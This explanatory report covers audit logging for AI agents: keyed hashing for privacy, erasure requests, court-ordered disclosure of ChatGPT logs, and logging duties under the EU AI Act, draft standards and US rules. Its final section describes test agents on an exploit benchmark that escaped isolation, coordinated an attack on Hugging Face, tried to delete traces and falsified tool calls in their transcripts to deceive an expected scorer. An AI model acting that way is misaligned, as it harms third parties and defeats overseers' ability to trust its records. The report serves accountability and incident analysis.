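A plain hash of a phone number is not anonymous. Although nobody can run a hash function backwards, a thief can hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

There are 10¹⁰ ten-digit numbers. At 10⁹ hashes a second, which a good graphics card can exceed, trying them all takes

10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 seconds

At a billion guesses per second, an eight-digit account number takes a tenth of a second to guess. A thief can even guess a whole e-mail if he knows the company's standard wording and has a list of its 50,000 customers, because only the name and the account number are missing. That leaves 50,000 × 10⁸ = 5 × 10¹² possible e-mails, which take about 83 minutes to try.

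Adding a random value, called a salt, to each phone number before hashing it stops someone who steals the log from using one precomputed table to look up every number. But if the salt is stored next to the hash, the thief can still recover each number in ten seconds.

The remedy is to make the fingerprint depend on a secret key:

f = HMAC(k, m)

Here m is the text, k is the key, and HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. If k is 256 random bits, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A thief who has the log but not the key would need around 10⁶⁰ years to try them all at the same speed. The company must keep the key on a different system from the log, or the thief may get both.

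If a company uses one key for the whole log, the same phone number always produces the same fingerprint, so investigators can find all the entries about a customer without seeing the number. But someone who steals the log can also see which entries are about the same customer. And if the company gives an auditor the key to check one entry, the auditor can test guesses at every customer's number.

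A different key for every entry would prevent both, but make the entries impossible to search or compare. The auditor needs the fingerprints at E5 and E6 to match if the approved and sent texts are the same, so those two entries must use the same key. One fingerprint key per customer is a reasonable compromise, because the company can then give a customer's lawyer the key for that customer alone.

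### What each technique costs an auditor

| Technique | What the auditor can still do | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before writing | Read the rest of the text | The removed words, permanently |
| Keyed fingerprint instead of text | Confirm that a copy is genuine | The text, if nobody kept a copy |
| Text stored outside the chain | Read everything until the company deletes it | The text after deletion |
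| Separate encryption key for each person | Read everything until the company destroys the key | Everything encrypted with that key |
| Shorter retention for more sensitive data | Use the short event records for years | The text, if the complaint comes late |

AWS recommends redacting personal data before it reaches the log, and calls this the only reliable place to do it. But any mistake is then permanent. In the example, a redaction filter that looks for digits would remove the account number from the blocked draft at E3. If the agent then wrote the number in words, the filter would miss it at E6, as the policy check did, and the log would keep the number from the e-mail that was sent.

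Labelled placeholders reduce the damage. If the filter replaces the number with "account number A" at both E2 and E3, an auditor can see that the agent copied the number from the database but can't see the number itself.

Storing the text outside the chain preserves more evidence, because the company can keep the text until it has a reason to delete it. As with unlawful content, an erasure request could be a pretext for hiding the first draft, so the same two-person rule should apply.

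If the company encrypts each customer's text with a separate key, it can make every copy of that text unreadable at once by destroying the key and every backup of the key. This works even for copies of the text in backups that the company couldn't practically search. But the key store becomes a weak point, since an accident there could destroy the evidence of thousands of runs.

Separate keys also get complicated when one text concerns several people. If the query at E2 returned three customers' records, the software should encrypt each record with that customer's key, or one customer's deletion request would erase all three. An e-mail to one person about another is harder to divide. The software can encrypt it twice, once with each person's key, but then either person's request would make it unreadable for everyone.

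Retention periods can differ by type of data. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for logs used to investigate recent incidents, and one to seven years for compliance logs. The company could keep reasoning traces for 14 days, e-mail texts for 90 days and event records for several years. If someone complained on day 100, the auditor could then see the sequence of events but not the drafts. If the recipient still had the e-mail, the auditor could check it against the fingerprint at E6, but nobody outside the company would have a copy of the blocked draft. If a complaint arrives in time, the company should suspend deletion for that run.

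AWS also recommends the stricter mode of write-once storage for compliance logs. Nobody can delete data early in this mode, so the company should store only the short event records there.

### An erasure request

Suppose the e-mail contained a customer's account number and went to someone else. Once the recipient's complaint is closed and nobody can bring a claim over it any more, the customer asks the company to erase her data.

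Each event record in the chain contains the time, the agent, the tool, the policy decision and a keyed fingerprint of the text. The company stores the texts themselves separately, encrypted with her key, and keeps an index that links her name to the entries about her.

1. The privacy officer confirms the customer's identity and uses the index to find her entries. All six events involve texts that mention her.
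2. A lawyer checks whether an exception applies or an investigation still needs the texts.
3. Two people delete the encrypted texts and destroy her encryption key and fingerprint key, with all backups of both.
4. They delete her line from the index.
5. The software appends an entry with the time, the legal ground, the two people's identifiers and the identifiers of the six entries, but not her name.
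6. The company asks the mail provider, the model provider and any auditor with an exported copy to delete theirs.

The chain still verifies because its links depend on the event records, not the deleted texts. The fingerprints in those records haven't changed, though they are now meaningless strings. The EDPB describes the result as an anonymised transaction that has lost its meaning but still lets others verify the rest of the chain.

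The auditor has lost much more than the chain:

| Question | After erasure |
|---|---|
| E2: When did the agent query the database, and with which tool? | Answerable |
| E2: Whose records did it receive? | Lost |
| E2: Did the employee's request call for those records? | Lost |
| E2: Did the database return more than the agent asked for? | Lost |
| E2: Did the result contain a planted instruction? | Lost |
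| E6: When did the agent send the e-mail, and did the policy check allow it? | Answerable |
| E6: Was it the text that the human approved at E5? | Answerable, because the two fingerprints still match |
| E6: Who received it? | Lost |
| E6: Did it disclose too much? | Lost |
| E6: Is a copy that someone produces later genuine? | Lost, because checking it requires the fingerprint key |

The company could save some of these answers by recording neutral findings before it deletes the texts, such as "the request named one customer and the database returned three". Later auditors would have to trust whoever wrote the findings.

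The remaining entries may also still identify her. If the database's own log shows a query for her name at exactly the time of E2, anyone with both logs can tell who she is. The company must delete or anonymise that line too. If she becomes a customer again, she needs new keys so nobody can connect her new entries with the old ones.

### Studying conversations in bulk

A company that wants to study general patterns in how people use an agent may not need to show anyone the text of the conversations. *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. A language model summarises features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software groups similar conversations, and a model describes each group, leaving out private details. The system drops grothat contain too few users or conversations,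 and analysts see only the descriptions and sizes of the remaining groups.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so reviewers reading them one at a time would probably have missed the network.

A system like Clio might report a group of 200 runs in which the e-mail agent rewrote a blocked e-mail. It would probably miss a fault that occurred only twice, because the rule that protects small groups of people also hides rare events. It also couldn't settle the complaint about a particular e-mail. A model has to read the original texts, so the company must keep them at least until the analysis is done. If it then deletes them, it can't use them to answer new questions.

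### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

A copyright case against OpenAI has tested how far courts will go in ordering companies to preserve and disclose logs of this kind. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. ChatGPT's logs could show how often it had repeated their articles to users.

In January 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation" of the logs. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would (Wang, 2025), and she ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, including conversations that users had deleted and those that privacy laws might require it to erase.

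OpenAI (2025) objected that the order to preserve user data threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users without evidence to justify it. District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Whether or not that inference was sound, deletion on request biases the records left for auditors, because people with something to hide have more reason to ask for it.

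OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already set aside. By then the parties were disputing which logs the publishers could read. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the first demand was for 1.4 billion conversations. The parties later argued over a sample of 20 million, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it in de-identified form. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), a law firm's newsletter.

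OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called this one of the largest transfers of private personal information a federal court had ever ordered. It argued that, by the publishers' own admission, only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations (0.001% to 0.006%) might support their claim that ChatGPT repeats articles word for word. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the matches.

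Wang rejected this alternative, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

The small percentage is a strong argument for protecting privacy, since nearly all of those users have nothing to do with the case, but a weaker one for limiting the evidence to search results. If OpenAI chose the search terms, it would control which conversations its opponents saw, and a search for exact sentences would miss close paraphrases. To check how rare the copying is, the publishers also need the conversations that don't match.

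OpenAI has since complied. It says it removed or masked personal information and restricted the publishers' ability to copy or print irrelevant conversations. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She postponed a decision on the publishers' request for sanctions.

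In July, News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a motion for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI mischaracterised searchable collections of logs it had already de-identified, and that this forced them to accept the sample of 20 million logs. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, a news aggregator's summary of the filings, the publishers also say that billions of redactions in the sample hid the names of newspapers and reporters, which made the logs hard to search.

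These allegations come from one side, which heard the second from someone else. But a redaction filter could easily have that effect, because a reporter's name is personal data and, in a copied article, also evidence of who wrote the text.

### What model providers keep

The company in the example may delete its own copy of a text while its model provider still has one. Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI generally kept business customers' API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers could arrange zero data retention, under which OpenAI did not store this content after processing the request. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' conversations for up to five years if the consumers let it train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Such terms change often and have exceptions for legal duties and suspected abuse, so the company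 in the example needs to check its current contract.

The 2025 preservation order overrode some of these periods. OpenAI said at the time that the order affected business customers except those with zero retention. An agent's prompts could have stayed in OpenAI's separate store for months past their 30-day limit. A company that had promised to erase its own customers' data within 30 days would then have broken that promise through no action of its own.

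Zero retention avoids this, because a provider can't hand over text that it never stored. But the provider also can't give an auditor a copy of the draft if the company's runtime fails to save it at E4. The contract covers only the provider, not the company's own log, the database or the mail service. A company that chooses zero retention should save the model's output before the agent acts on it, and set its own date for deleting that output.

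## What the law requires

A law can require a company to record events, keep the records for a certain time, protect them from alteration, or give them to someone outside the company. These duties are separate. A company might record the blocked e-mail at E3 as the law requires, then lawfully delete the entry a few months later, or keep it for years on a server where an administrator can edit it.

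### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. It has no separate category for agents, so whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on the use its provider intends.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III. According to National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It can also be part of a product, such as a medical device or machinery, if the product safety laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess that product.

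The e-mail agent in the example is probably not high-risk, even though it handles personal data. It would normally be high-risk if the company used it to shortlist job applicants or evaluate staff, for instance by ranking approvers by speed. An Annex III system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people.

A company can also take on a provider's duties without building anything. Article 25 treats a company that buys a general office agent and sets it to shortlist applicants as the provider of a high-risk system. Some cases remain unclear. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk.

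None of the logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates, as set out in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, are:

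- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I

The updated text of *Article 19* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Agents change often, so they may not stay exempt for long, though a new prompt template is presumably not a significant design change.

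### The duty to record

Article 12 applies to the design of the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification
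- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on sale
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

"Automatic" rules out logs that staff write by hand, but it doesn't clearly rule out an agent that writes its own entries, because software still produces them without human help. The provider therefore decides whether to record events independently of the agent, which matters a great deal to auditors.

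Article 12 also doesn't list required fields for most systems. It requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. If the agent in the example were high-risk, its provider could hardly leave blocked attempts out of the log, since they are obviously relevant to monitoring. It would be harder to argue that the article requires a hash of the text the approver saw at E5.

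The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked the input
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

An auditor could use these fields to find out who confirmed a mistaken match, but not how often the system searched without finding one, because the input has to be logged only for matches. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, mistakenly treats a nearly identical list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A recruiter who followed the guide would try to log a reference database that the agent doesn't have.

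*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply where people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about roles, delegation and oversight. At E5, for example, an entry with the approver's name doesn't show whether he knew about the earlier block. Article 12's third purpose gives the argument some support, because a deployer can't monitor an agent properly without seeing how staff supervise it. But Article 12 doesn't mention interactions between people and the system outside the biometric case, so a court might find a less detailed log sufficient.

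### The duty to keep

Providers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) imposes the same minimum on deployers. The Act allows other laws, particularly data protection law, to change the period, so the six-month minimum doesn't automatically override the GDPR's limits on storage. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents those rules already require (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

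Six months is short for some Annex III uses. A rejected job applicant may learn only a year later that the agent treated similar applicants the same way. By contrast, Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in the fifth year could read how the designers meant the agent to work but might find no record of what it did.

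Both duties apply only to logs "under their control". Suppose a software firm sells a recruitment agent that a hospital runs on its own servers. The firm never receives the logs, so the hospital has to keep them. If the firm instead runs the agent as an online service, the firm has to keep the main log, and the hospital may have only a list of results to keep.

The Act leaves gaps when more companies are involved. The recruitment agent may call a model on one company's servers and a mail service on another's. If neither company is the provider or deployer of the high-risk system, their logs fall outside both duties unless a contract gives the hospital or the software firm control over them. The Act doesn't define "control", so it is unclear whether a firm controls a log that it may download on request but has never downloaded. A careful deployer would settle this in the contract and export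 the entries before the supplier deletes them.

### The duty to hand over

Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a national authority can demand access to the logs by making a reasoned request to the provider. Here too, only logs under the provider's control are covered (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). The authority can also demand the documents that demonstrate the system's compliance. It must treat what it receives as confidential.

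Article 21 doesn't mention deployers. They have a general duty under Article 26 to cooperate with the authorities, which probably covers handing over logs but is less explicit. In the hospital's case, the more explicit duty under Article 21 falls on the software firm, which has no logs to hand over.

These articles give nobody else access to the logs. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the hospital to explain the agent's role in the decision, but she can't use that article to check the explanation against the log. She would have to rely on data protection law, a court order or the authority. Article 21 gives outside auditors no right of access either. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies promised to admit them.

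### Does Article 12 require tamper-proof logs?

Some vendors suggest that the law requires tamper-evident logs. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* presents "immutable audit traces", hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures as the way to comply with the article. A buyer could easily conclude that the law demands them, though TensorTrail's own summary of the article mentions none of them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12* says the article requires "post-hoc verification" of compliance, but that phrase isn't in the article.

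Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep logs, so deleting them within six months would be a breach, and replacing them with edited versions presumably would be too. But neither article requires any technical means of preventing or detecting edits, and Article 12 doesn't mention alteration, deletion, hashes, signatures or write-once storage.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging that makes a system's operation traceable to an appropriate degree. A vendor could argue that a log anyone can edit provides no real traceability. That is a reason to read the article as requiring some protection against alteration, at least for dangerous uses, but not a particular method. A permission that stops the administrator from editing entries might be enough.

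Other parts of the Act give indirect protection:

- Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It doesn't mention the logs, and a dishonest administrator isn't an outsider.
- Article 73 bars a provider that is investigating a serious incident from altering the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. Whether the stored logs are part of "the system" is open to argument.
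- Article 99 provides for fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, generally whichever is higher, for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that handed over an edited log would risk this fine, but only if the authority could tell that someone had edited it.

European drafters have proposed an explicit rule against altering logs, though not in a standard for the AI Act. EN 304 621, a working draft from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, requires that a product's log data "shall be protected from modification including their deletion".

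The vendors' claim therefore misstates Article 12. A company could have a perfect hash chain and still breach the article if the chain left out events that must be recorded. Hash chains and outside witnesses are still worth buying for a company that wants evidence others will believe.

### What the draft standards add

Laws like the AI Act leave much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows a harmonised European standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. This applies only after the European Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show that their own solution is good enough.

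Two draft standards deal with logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the technical side of AI logs, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour that keeps two committees from doing the same work.

The international draft deals with several problems from the e-mail example. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the draft covers failed operations, retries, escalation to a human and recovery steps. An engineer who followed that part would probably log the block at E3 and the second attempt. The draft doesn't require a fixed format, so two companies could follow it and still produce logs that an auditor can't easily combine.

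The draft requires a scheme that determines who can read, write or delete logs. Third parties may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. This condition protects the people recorded in the log, but a company could also use it to deny logs to a small auditor with modest computer security. VDE's summary mentions secure backups and strict access controls, but not hash chains, signatures or witnesses. An administrator with permission to delete logs could therefore comply with the access scheme and still remove E3.

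The ISO/IEC draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) states in its introduction that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, so there is good reason to review the list of events regularly.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, as prEN 18229-1 is called, is more closely tied to the law. Three of its provisions go beyond the wording of Article 12:

- It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct, from the logs, enough of how the system was functioning for an authority or provider to verify that it matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose.
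- It counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. An approval that should have come before E6 but never did could therefore need an entry of its own.
- If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must plan for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a medical device, this could be much longer than six months.

The definition of traceability is narrower than what the complaint investigator needs. It covers whether the agent behaved like the product on sale, and a log could establish this without showing whether the employee's request justified the query at E2. The draft also has a clause on log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy. It defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is broader than resistance to tampering.

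Neither standard is finished. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage, and ISO/IEC's entry in a European standards catalogue still listed it as a final draft in mid-November. The European draft went out for public comment on 28 May. In Serbia, the comment period ran until 27 July, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by ISS, the national standards body. CEN gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave the Commission about six months to review the standard before the first deadline.

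The committee can skip the final vote to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if the committee does this after a positive consultation, it will deal with the comments in the next version. So if someone objected this summer that the clause on log protection was too weak, the first published version might still contain that clause unchanged.

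On 14 October, the Official Journal cited EN 18286 on quality management, the only AI Act standard it has cited so far this autumn (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Following that standard does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 12.

### Older rules against alteration

Financial and medical regulators faced the problem of editable records long before AI agents became a concern, and two American rules address it directly.

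Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep many of their records for three or six years. These records include the business communications they send and any approvals of them. If the company in the example were a broker-dealer, the rule would cover the e-mail at E6 and the approval at E5. It probably wouldn't cover the blocked draft, because the firm never sent it. The fact that an agent made the database query at E2 probably wouldn't be enough for the rule to cover it.

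From 1997, firms that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage. Many of them found that this meant maintaining a second copy just for the regulator, on a system that nobody used for daily work. The SEC amended the rule in 2022 and now lets them choose between write-once storage and an audit trail of changes. Under the second option, the system must record:

- every modification and deletion
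- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes a record
- the identity of the person responsible, where applicable
- whatever else is needed to recreate the original

An administrator could then alter the stored e-mail, but the system would have to keep the original recoverable and show who changed it and when. This resembles the superseding entries described earlier and suits a firm that has to correct records. Its weakness is that the firm may run the system that records the changes, and the rule doesn't require an outside witness.

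The duty to hand over records is stricter than in the AI Act. Firms must promptly give SEC staff complete, readable copies. They must also designate a senior executive or an outside party who undertakes to supply the electronic records if the firm fails to.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the other rule, 21 CFR Part 11, in 1997. It covers electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as a drug factory's production records. Systems must keep a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of entries and actions that create, modify or delete a record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", so if a technician corrects a temperature from 81 degrees to 18, an inspector must still be able to see the 81. The factory must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA review and copy it.

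Part 11 is also more specific than the AI Act about approvals. A signed electronic record must show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means. Applying these rules to the e-mail would largely solve the problem of a log that shows an approval but not which text the human approved.

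Part 11, the FDA's rule on electronic records, assumes a human "operator", and it isn't obvious how it applies when an AI agent enters data such as a temperature. The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would not normally enforce the rule's audit-trail provision, though it would still enforce the other rules that require the records. A system that a company calls "Part 11 compliant" may therefore never have had its audit trail inspected.

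Both American rules protect particular business records, whether a person or software produced them. An agent at a brokerage could therefore satisfy Rule 17a-4 with a complete archive of sent e-mails and no record of how it came to write them. The AI Act instead requires the system to log its own operation. NIST's controls on audit information include stronger protections, but they bind mainly US federal agencies.

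### State laws on frontier developers

American states have begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest of them to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and use outside assessors. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. If they redact a published document, they must keep the redacted text for five years.

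SB 53 requires developers to write and keep documents about risk, but it doesn't require a runtime log, which is a record of the tool calls an agent makes while it runs. A developer could describe its monitoring in its frontier AI framework, report an incident on time, and still have too few log entries to reconstruct what its agent did.

Illinois SB 315 and California's 2026 laws on AI auditing concern the power of outside auditors to examine AI developers. An auditor's right to inspect a company's records doesn't oblige the company to create any. These laws guarantee a runtime log only to the extent that they also require the developer to record its agents' actions and specify how long it must keep the entries. Without those requirements, an auditor with a right to see "all relevant records" would get a policy document and whatever logs the engineers happened to save.

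The AI Act also leaves this gap open for agents that a developer is still testing. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory could therefore run a thousand agents in an internal evaluation without being required to log them under Article 12.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Record | Keep | Protect from change | Hand over | Main gap |
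|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Automatic logging built into the system | At least six months, if under the company's control | No explicit duty | To authorities, on a reasoned request | Most office agents, edits by the company, and logs held by other suppliers |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Errors, retries, human interventions and missing events | Longer where harm is irreversible | Access controls and a clause on log protection | To third parties that can keep the logs secure | Unfinished, and voluntary once published |
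| SEC Rule 17a-4 | None of its own, since a companion rule says which records firms must create | Three or six years for many records | Write-once storage, or a trail of every change | To SEC staff, promptly | Unsent drafts and most tool calls |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Creation, modification and deletion of records that FDA rules require | As long as the record itself | Earlier entries must stay visible | To the FDA, for review and copying | Unclear for agents, and rarely enforced on its own |
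| California SB 53 | Risk documents and incident reports | Five years for redacted text | No duty for logs | Incident reports to the state | No runtime log |

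## What the records of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion showed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI models exploit software vulnerabilities, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The AI Act generally exempts this kind of internal test from its logging rules. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give these counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July.

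### Four sets of records

No single organisation had all the evidence.

| Source | Records | Best evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts of each agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, the agents' messages, and infrastructure logs | What the agents planned and why | The agents could interfere with some of the software involved |
| Hugging Face | Platform logs and security data | What reached its systems | Nothing to identify the agents' operator |
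| An outside code sandbox that the agents used as a staging point | The agents' own logs | The commands they issued | The agents controlled the sandbox |
| Public websites | Files and coded links that the agents left behind | Some of the agents' tools and scripts | Scattered and incomplete |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous agent system but does not identify the model that ran it. OpenAI had the transcripts but took time to connect them with Hugging Face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

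Identifying the operator required someone to compare the two companies' records. Better logging at Hugging Face probably wouldn't have identified the operator sooner, because an intruder has no reason to supply an honest identifier.

### How Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered the agents' logs from the outside sandbox, matched them with Hugging Face's own platform logs, and grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's companion animation, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions. They ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute.

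The matching was important because the agents controlled the sandbox but not Hugging Face's platform logs.

It is harder to establish what the company failed to retrieve. The company counts the actions that it was "able to recover", so the total, and therefore the share recovered, is unknown. It deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material. Its first disclosure also mentions "tens of thousands of automated actions" but a log of "more than 17,000 recorded events". The wording may be loose, or many actions may have left no entry. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, warns against drawing strong conclusions from such gaps. Even if the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction of data, some data may have left by a route that those logs didn't cover.

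Hugging Face used AI agents to read the log, which it says took hours instead of days. The company first tried leading models through their providers' online services. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the requests were blocked by the providers' safety filters, which couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. It advises others to test a model of this kind before they need one.

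### What the agents left in public

Outsiders found further evidence without access to either company's logs. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, a report by the security company HiddenLayer, examines files that the agents had stored in two public repositories. According to a version of the report in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, HiddenLayer catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510 (94%), but the agents had uploaded the files over eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of a campaign that lasted roughly 108 hours.

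In September, researchers found a much larger collection. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads from public web links. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched its evidence and said it already had copies of them, but it hadn't known about this list of links. The number of payloads can't be compared with the 17,613 actions, because one payload may contain many commands or may never have run.

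Neither company controlled these links, so they provide a useful outside check. They also breached confidentiality, because they had been public for more than two months and contained access keys, which Hugging Face says it revoked in July. The researchers removed credentials, personal data and details of Hugging Face's systems before publishing their dataset. They also report that agents tried to delete traces of their own work.

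### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI defined the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the shorter period, 7 to 13 July.)

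They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some transcripts from the first set. The additional records changed their understanding of events. They had thought "PHASEONE", which appears often in the messages, meant a phase of a project. On the third visit, they learned that it usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work.

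To estimate the transcripts' coverage, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But most transcripts had small gaps, partly because agents' working environments had restarted, and some ended early. They therefore estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the board's activity. An estimate of 90% from a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

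This figure covers only activity on the message board. OpenAI found the larger set by searching for mentions of the board, so it could be missing agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere, though the investigators believe these were a small minority.

The transcripts also lacked a basic field, the time of each action. They gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. In the e-mail example, such a transcript would show that E5 came before E6 in one agent's run, but it would be hard to compare with another company's log.

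They couldn't replay the runs with the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That model, an internal research model, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, accounted for the rest.

### False entries in the transcripts

The agents' reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any solution obtained by cheating, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Some agents developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run.

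At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain clear evidence of falsified tool calls. The widely repeated figure of 7% is therefore a share of the transcripts reviewed, not of tool calls. It also doesn't show how many of all the agents in the test falsified their records, because the investigators reviewed only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents and chose those agents for their connection with the incident.

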